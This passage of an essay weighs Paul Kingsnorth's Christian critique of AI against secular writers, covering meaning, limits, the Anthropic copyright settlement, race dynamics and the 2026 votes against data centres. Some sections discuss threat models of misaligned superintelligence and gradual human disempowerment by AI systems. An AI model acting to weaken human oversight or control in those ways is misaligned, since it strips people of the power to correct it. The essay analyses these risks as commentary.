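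Bostrom suggests that life might contain so much pleasure and beauty that a shortage of meaning would matter less. AI could also set people absorbing challenges, which he calls artificial purpose. He also argues that meaning may not require achievement. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value, which people in a solved world could no longer do. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate the good that is already there.

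A Christian should find that hard to dismiss, because Kingsnorth's own church honours monks who spend their lives in prayer and produce very little. But a monk believes that God is there to receive his love, and he didn't design his own longing for God, whereas Bostrom's utopians could adjust what they long for.

Hammerton complains that Bostrom never says how to weigh rich experience against lost meaning, so readers can't tell whether the first makes up for the second. Bostrom also doesn't systematically defend his account of meaning against its rivals. Secular writers have clearly seen the problem, but Bostrom, at least, hasn't solved it.

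### Which limits

Kingsnorth believes that people need limits they didn't choose, and that these come from nature and ultimately from God. He told The American Conservative that without this belief every limit comes to look like oppression. He also quoted C. S. Lewis's question in *The Abolition of Man* about who will have won when human nature finally surrenders to man. Lewis worried that the power to remake human nature is really the power of some people over everyone who comes after them.

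A related argument requires no belief in God. If people can edit their own desires, their later satisfaction is little evidence that they chose well, because they could have edited themselves to be satisfied with anything. A body and a death they did not choose at least give them something fixed to judge by. People could instead judge each change by the values they hold before making it, as a drinker does when deciding to stop wanting alcohol. That seems right for small changes, but it is less reassuring for a long series in which each step looks fine to the person taking it and the person at the end has almost nothing in common with the person at the start.

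Bostrom is dismissive of the idea that what is given is good. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024) quotes a footnote in which he imagines an advanced civilisation that arrives on Earth and insists on preserving the planet's ecosystem, including human psychopaths, in its natural splendour. Kingsnorth could answer that he asks people to accept limits themselves, whereas these visitors impose limits on others.

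The best argument against Kingsnorth is that this answer doesn't work for disease. Smallpox, famine and death in childbirth were limits too, and they fell on people who had not chosen them, many of them children. An adult may be practising asceticism by declining a cure, but not by declining one on behalf of somebody else's child. Labaree adds in the Cleveland Review of Books that Kingsnorth rejects the state as an instrument of oppression without acknowledging that medical science may depend on it.

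Kingsnorth doesn't have to defend every limit. He told The American Conservative that the green movement used to argue about what the limits should be, whether they were flexible and whether they were right or wrong. He could draw a line between healing and redesign, accepting a vaccine that lets a child grow into an ordinary adult but rejecting a mind upload that replaces the adult with something else. Ageing is the difficult case, since treating it would look like medicine but could remove the limit on how long people live. Amodei admits in a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace* that there are "obvious biological differences" between curing diseases and slowing ageing, but he relies on the long upward trend in lifespans and expects science to continue it. His forecast leaves open whether the change would be good.

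The history of hunger and illness refutes a general defence of limits, but not the narrower claim that a mortal life in one body has a shape that an endless life would lack. That claim is untested because everyone so far has lived a mortal life in one body.

### Kingsnorth's reading of Amodei

In *Writers Against AI*, Kingsnorth's main opponent is Amodei. He reads Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* as a hymn to progress that H. G. Wells might have written. He also discusses Amodei's much darker essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), which sets out five kinds of danger, from AI that turns on humanity to mass unemployment. Kingsnorth says Amodei struggles in both essays with the biggest question: if machines can do everything, what is the point of humanity?

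He is mostly right about this. Amodei writes in the first essay that his section on meaning is short because of "a lack of clear answers", and in the second, human purpose gets a single entry near the end of a very long text. But Amodei gives the same answer in both essays, that purpose never depended on being the best at something or on producing economic value. He enjoys video games, swimming and cycling up mountains, and it doesn't bother him that other people are much better at them. Kingsnorth partly agrees, since he writes that telling stories is "neither a job nor a career" but something all humans do.

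Amodei also says that meaning comes mostly from human relationships, which is hard to reconcile with an example in his second essay. During a difficult pregnancy, his sister found that Claude had a better bedside manner than her care providers. This is good for a frightened patient, but if an AI can be kinder and more patient than the people around her, it competes with the relationships that Amodei expects to give life meaning once work has gone. He sees some of this danger, and worries about romantic attachments to AIs and about people being "puppeted" by an AI through every moment of a pleasant life without freedom or pride.

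Kingsnorth is less reliable on Amodei's view of whether AIs will obey us. He reports Amodei as expecting AIs that "will not be especially motivated to obey the humans around them". Amodei actually writes that their motives could range from "completely pliant and obedient" to "strange and alien". Amodei calls misalignment a real risk but rejects the idea that it is inevitable "or even probable, from first principles". Kingsnorth presents this range of possibilities as a prediction, then quotes the passage about the range in his next paragraph. He is also selective about uploading. He borrows Amodei's phrase "physical limitations" to describe what the people of *Alexandria* refuse to leave, but omits that Amodei finds the risks of uploading "disquieting".

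The mistake about obedience also weakens Kingsnorth's own case. If he argues that AIs won't obey, he is repeating the existential-risk argument, while his distinctive objection is to AIs that do obey.

### Handing over decisions

In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies began arguing in public about a version of the same question. Madison Mills reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026), that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Their reasoning resembles the usual argument for self-driving cars, that once a machine is demonstrably better at preventing deaths, more people die if humans insist on making the decision. Mills quoted Amodei as saying that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over", and reported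 that he also expects many cases where people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Mills also cites *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei imagines AI systems giving out resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. Amodei offers this only as one of several guesses about a future economy, and says they all have "tons of possible problems".

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the idea terrible. Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he said society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security, and that Axios had confused AI governing people with AI completing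 a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei didn't address his previous remarks on the topic, although Castro reports that he pointed to earlier essays and interviews in which he had called for democratic oversight.

Amodei's distinction is real, but it may not hold up for long in practice. People could hand driving over to AI, then diagnosis, then research, then the drafting of regulations, each time for a good reason, without ever voting on the overall change. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Formal control is worth little to a parliament that can't understand what it is voting on.

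Kingsnorth wouldn't be comfortable siding with Wang and Altman, though readers might expect him to. He told The American Conservative that a desire for control is perhaps what defines the modern Western mind. A superintelligence that managed the climate and redesigned the body on request, under firm human command, would satisfy everyone in this dispute, but it would also be the finished form of what Kingsnorth calls the Machine.

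### The pirated novel

Even if AI did exactly what it was told, the AI-ethics critics would ask who gets to give the instructions, because somebody would still own the system. Amodei shares this concern, and writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that democracy depends on the economy's need for ordinary people and may stop working if they lose that leverage.

Kingsnorth writes that Anthropic pirated *Alexandria*, along with three of his other books, and used it to train its models. Authors and publishers sued, and in September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, which he describes as the largest copyright settlement in American history. He also calls it peanuts. It was less than half of one per cent of the company's valuation, which he put at nearly $350 billion when he wrote. Judge William Alsup had ruled that June that training a model on books was fair use, but that building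 a library of pirated copies was not. Under that ruling, a company could buy one copy of *Alexandria* and train on it without asking Kingsnorth.

Critics like Bender and Hanna think the wrong here is that a powerful company took people's work without consent or pay. Better laws could fix much of that by requiring companies to ask authors first and pay them properly.

Kingsnorth is angry about the theft and pleased that "the little guy" won something. But he also writes, "I don't much care about jobs - even mine", though he limits this to the essay, which is about stories and not economics. He notes that newspapers worried less when blacksmiths lost their livelihoods. He grants that plenty of machine-written novels may be better than human ones. He fears that people who live among endless machine-made stories will lose the quiet in which they make their own, and eventually the ability to tell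 what is real. His evidence is a literature professor whose students can no longer concentrate on a whole novel. This is one anecdote, and smartphones could explain it as well as AI could.

If Anthropic had asked Kingsnorth's permission and offered him a fortune, and he had accepted, the critics would have far less to complain about, though they might still object to one company holding so much power. But a machine would still be telling stories to his grandchildren.

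## What drives AI forward, and what could stop it

Many of the people who say AI could end in catastrophe are also building it. Kingsnorth and the secular writers on AI risk explain this differently, and their explanations largely determine what they think could stop the people building AI.

Kingsnorth doesn't believe that money is the real reason people are building AI. In "The Universal", he grants that people can tell stories about growth and efficiency, then asks why they are really doing it. He told Sayers that the builders are repeating the sin in Genesis, taking the forbidden fruit to "become as the gods". He also suspects that some spiritual being may be encouraging them. Several secular writers describe a process that needs no such being and can continue even if everyone involved dislikes it.

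### Moloch and the two labs

The best-known account of such a process is *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Its title comes from a poem by Allen Ginsberg about Moloch, a god in the Hebrew Bible to whom people sacrificed children. In Alexander's account, one of several competing rivals finds that it can get ahead by giving up something they all value. The others then have to give it up too, or fall behind. In the end, their relative positions are roughly the same as before, but they have all lost the thing they gave up.

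In a hypothetical example, two AI labs compete for a market worth 100. Each can spend six months testing its new model for dangerous behaviour or skip the tests. If both make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one skips, it launches first and takes 80. Each lab counts a disaster as a loss of 400, and each decision to skip raises the chance of one by five percentage points, which lowers each lab's expected result by 20. The table gives lab A's result first.

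| | Lab B tests | Lab B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A tests** | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| **Lab A skips** | 60, 0 | 10, 10 |

Each lab gets 10 more by skipping, whatever the other lab does. So both skip and end up with 10 each, when they could have had 50 each if neither had skipped.

A government could solve this by fining any lab that skips testing. Any fine above 10 would make both labs test, without making either care more about safety. The labs could also come to care more themselves. If each counted the disaster as a loss of more than 600, the added risk would outweigh the 30 it gains in sales by skipping. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* similarly argues that the trap weakens if people are even slightly unselfish. The fine is roughly Yudkowsky's remedy, and caring more is roughly Kingsnorth's. But both labs have to care more, because if only one does, the other takes most of the market.

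Competition is only part of what drives AI forward. Executives who believed that skipping the tests added five percentage points to the chance of killing everyone, including their own children, would surely consider that worse than losing six times the whole market. If they still skip the tests, they may think that a rival will build the AI anyway, so their choice hardly changes the risk. Or they may want something from AI besides sales, such as an end to disease and death. Kingsnorth's explanation is most useful here, because it is about what people want.

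Alexander's solution would alarm Kingsnorth. Alexander thinks humanity's best hope is to build a "Gardener", a superintelligence that protects human values and is too powerful for anything to compete with. He says he wants to "kill God", meaning the blind forces of competition and natural selection. Kingsnorth complains that people are building AI to take God's place, and Alexander, who doesn't believe in a literal demon, recommends something close to that.

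Kingsnorth also uses Ginsberg's poem. In a passage Labaree quotes in the Cleveland Review of Books, Kingsnorth writes that Moloch wants sacrifice, including the sacrifice of children. Alexander uses the demon as a figure of speech. Kahan explains in *Meditations on meditations on Moloch* that imagining the system as an agent helps people notice how far it is from being one.

Labaree relies on much the same idea when he answers Kingsnorth that no one is behind any of this. He writes that most of what people do has no plan, unlike a machine, which has a design. He thinks people are filling the world with bots just as they filled the atmosphere with carbon, under the direction of "mediocrities". This is a good reply to the idea of a demon, but it weakens the rest of Kingsnorth's case less, since people can share a tendency to prize efficiency without anyone having designed it.

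### Disempowerment without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. Its premise is that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems can't run without people. For over a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to pay for labour, so businesses have customers with wages to spend. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing.

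Then AI takes over the work. Firms that insist on human oversight lose to firms that don't, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals. Each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it. But as wages shrink, people lose their power as customers, strikers and taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue, hardly tax their citizens, and so can listen to them less. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. If AI also did the policing, the government would no longer have to worry about officers refusing orders.

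Culture would also lose a safeguard. An ideology that ruined its followers used to disappear with them, but one that AI systems write and spread among themselves could survive without human followers.

These failures make each other worse. The obvious remedy for lost wages is for the state to hand out the income from AI, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues think people could end up like cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence, or could even be unable to afford food and land. This could happen even if every AI system did what its users asked, so solving alignment would not be enough to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more valuable the thing a rule forbids, the more firms and countries gain by evading it.

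Much of this could come from *Against the Machine*. In both accounts, refusing the technology gets harder every year. Kingsnorth complains that parking a car or visiting a library increasingly requires a screen, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that people may need AI to take part in some of their own culture, much as they now need lawyers to deal with courts. Both also discuss Sydney, which Kulveit and colleagues treat as an early example of a cultural pattern that spreads because machines can easily reproduce it. They say that Sydney's conversations went viral and so entered the training data of later models, and that a few lines of prompting could make another company's model behave similarly. This is probably the closest a secular account comes to describing a spirit in search of a body.

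The two accounts differ on the effects of industrialization. Kingsnorth says factories helped destroy the independent life of the villages. Kulveit and colleagues say that industrial economies needed educated workers, and that this need helped those workers win schools and political rights. They warn that the need could end. Kingsnorth would also object to a future in which people stayed firmly in charge and used AI to abolish death, while the disempowerment argument gives no reason to object to it.

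Kingsnorth might say that competition wears people down only because the competitors already share the Machine's worldview, but his own book contains a counterexample. According to Labaree, one of its central images is the Black Ships, the American fleet that arrived in 1853 to demand that Japan open itself to Western trade. The Japanese had to deal with the Machine whether or not they shared its worldview. A change of outlook would therefore have to reach those with the power to impose the Machine on others.

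Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. New technology has often provoked revolt, from the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, to the American screenwriters whose union fought for rules on AI in 2023. The objection is fair, though Jedlička admits that machine-breaking often had only a brief effect. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a strike works only while employers need the strikers, which would leave organised workers limited time to act.

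AI-ethics critics are suspicious of explanations in which nobody is responsible. In the two-lab example, somebody at each company decided to skip the tests, and investors paid for it. What a company gains by skipping them also depends partly on legislators and courts, who decide what it owes when its product hurts someone. Front Porch Republic's *In Defense of Our Country*, a June 2026 essay with an outlook close to Kingsnorth's, agrees with the critics here. It blames AI's creators, investors and government backers, and to a lesser extent its users, on the grounds that nobody blames a knife for a crime. Kingsnorth could hardly accept that comparison, because he denies that technology is neutral.

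Someone can believe in the trap and still blame the companies. Because of the trap, replacing one chief executive might change very little, but chief executives are still responsible for their decisions.

### An enforced halt

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree to stop the race. Yudkowsky (2023) had made the case in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in Time magazine that March in response to the open letter asking for a six-month pause. He called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the largest computer clusters, track sales of the chips used in them, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the states in the agreement should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of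 nuclear war.

Kingsnorth gave Sayers a cruder version. He said that Yudkowsky wants to bomb the data centres of any country developing AI and destroy its electricity network, and called him "a kind of Silicon Valley Ted Kaczynski", after the American recluse whose home-made bombs killed three people. This is unfair, because Yudkowsky didn't propose attacking electricity networks, and he was asking states to enforce an agreement between them, which is much closer to arms control than to a private bombing campaign. Kingsnorth is right that the proposal is drastic. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the airstrikes could fall on countries that had never signed the agreement.

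Kingsnorth was more respectful of Yudkowsky in his 2023 essay *The Neon God*, where he introduced him as a researcher whom people regard as a leader in his field. The comparison with Kaczynski is also odd coming from Kingsnorth. Repp observes that Kingsnorth himself defends many of Kaczynski's ideas, though with "remarkable saneness", and Kingsnorth told Sayers that bombing data centres would be a good idea if they were developing superhuman AI.

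Kingsnorth objects that trying to halt AI wouldn't work. In 2023 he wrote that no moratorium had followed the open letter and that none ever would. In 2025 he said that unless people's way of seeing changed, somebody would rebuild the data centres.

This argument is convincing against a lone bomber but weaker against a treaty, which is meant to change what people do while they still want the same things, as the fine does in the two-lab example. Governments phased out most of the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer without changing people's view of the world, although it helped that companies had substitutes to sell.

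But an AI treaty would have to hold for a long time. Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years, and that the cap on computing power would have to keep falling as training methods became more efficient. Cheating would therefore get easier, and the reasons to cheat would remain. One reader discussing the article on the forum LessWrong argued that people who believe only superintelligence can defeat ageing could see a thirty-year ban as mass manslaughter, with between 1.9 and 3.8 billion victims. Kingsnorth would find this view familiar. As long as many people hold it, some will work to end the ban.

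### Law and labour

AI-ethics critics would rather rely on lawsuits, liability rules and trade unions. These already exist, and a court can order a company to pay its victims without waiting for China to agree. Anthropic's settlement with authors shows that the sums can be large.

Liability works less well as the harm gets bigger. A company can't pay out more than it owns, and after human extinction there would be nobody to sue it. Rules against present harms could also fail to prevent superintelligence, since a laboratory that paid its data workers well, licensed every book and tested its products for bias could still build one. The rules might slow that work by making it more expensive, but they might also favour the richest companies, which can most easily afford to comply.

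### Refusing the machine

Kingsnorth's remedy is technological asceticism. "Asceticism" comes from the Greek *ascesis*, meaning self-discipline. In "The Universal" he describes a milder and a stricter form of it.

In the milder form, people who have to live with the internet decide which technologies they will accept and stick to that decision. Kingsnorth has no smartphone, won't scan QR codes and turns his computer off at weekends. He told Sayers that he will never use AI. In the stricter form, people take a hammer to their smartphones, sell their laptops, give up the internet for good and join others in building a community without screens. According to Crisis Magazine's *Against the Machine?*, the book borrows its terms for the two forms, "cooked" and "raw", from the anthropologist James C. Scott, who wrote about hill peoples in Asia who avoided rule by a central state.

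In February 2026 Kingsnorth launched a campaign, Writers Against AI, which asks writers to make three pledges: not to use AI in their work, not to support writers who do, and to support writers, illustrators and editors whose work is entirely human-made. He has no funding or plan and doesn't intend to run anything, because he thinks resistance can be as decentralised as the internet. The second pledge amounts to a boycott, which may have some effect on publishing. One author commented under the essay that she had been the first at her publisher to ask for a statement that her book involved no AI, and that the publisher now offers one to all its authors.

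None of this would protect anyone from a misaligned superintelligence, which would kill people whether or not they had smartphones. It also doesn't keep a refuser's work out of AI systems, as Kingsnorth found when Anthropic used *Alexandria*. He sees part of the difficulty. In "The Universal" he concedes that if people's online lives are helping to build their own replacement, moderation "is not going to cut it". In the later essay he writes that nobody can make people use AI, "not yet, at least".

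Kingsnorth might answer that asceticism is meant to save souls, not to win a political fight. He told Sayers, half joking, that Christians have less to fear from the Antichrist because everything gets sorted out afterwards. But readers who don't expect that ending will want to know what else they can do.

This is why Repp's complaint that the book offers no clear alternative matters. According to Repp, Kingsnorth imagines ascetics eventually forming small communities and rebuilding a local economy after the Machine destroys itself. That leaves out most people and the years before the collapse. In *Against The Machine: A Review*, Andrew Perlot fears that billions would die without modern food, medicine and trade, and says Kingsnorth doesn't suggest any policies that would help people live at the Machine's edges. The figure is a little unfair to Kingsnorth, who isn't proposing to shut down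 hospitals, but he doesn't make clear which parts of the system he would keep.

### The votes against data centres

American voters have since tried a more collective refusal. On 3 November 2026 they decided dozens of local measures on data centres, the huge buildings full of computers that train and run AI. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted 47 measures in ten states. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. Counts vary, and Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's figure of 41.

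In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council rezoned about 546 acres for data centres. Residents collected enough signatures to force a vote, and about 80% of voters chose to overturn the rezoning. Voters in Maine approved seven pauses or moratoriums. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that citizens, not officials, started more than half of the measures. The measures apply to buildings, not AI research, so they don't refute Kingsnorth's prediction, but they show that people can agree to stop something.

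Few of these voters seem to have been thinking mainly about superintelligence or the soul. In a national survey of 1,952 registered voters, 23% named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centres, while 15% named harm from AI, 15% strain on the power grid, and 13% water use. OpenAI paid for the survey and might well prefer people to worry about bills, but reporting from the campaigns also supports this finding. An organiser in northern Florida told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he knocked on a door. Mahoney also connects the votes to a long fight by Black environmental groups against pollution and for a say in what gets built near them. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes an organiser in Texas who said rural voters had noticed that the people closing their schools were giving billions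 to data centres.

These are mostly the same reasons that AI-ethics critics give, about who pays, who breathes the fumes and who decides. In the same survey, 28% said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the data centres themselves.

Lundry found that advisory questions asking whether people wanted data centres in their area averaged 81% for restriction, while procedural rules that never mentioned data centres averaged 51%. Kingsnorth could reasonably attribute some of this difference to place, one of his four Ps, since people were more willing to refuse a building they could picture in their own area.

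The votes also count against Kingsnorth's claim to Sayers that the global digital system has no central computer that anyone could hit with a pickaxe. That is true of the internet as a whole, but the most powerful AI needs enormous buildings, a lot of electricity and usually somebody's permission. But a developer who loses in one town can try another. When Stockton University polled New Jersey voters, they split 40% to 40% on data centres in the country as a whole, but 65% opposed one in their own town. Refusal by whole states would be harder to avoid. Gina Hinojosa, who was elected governor of Texas on the same night, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions.
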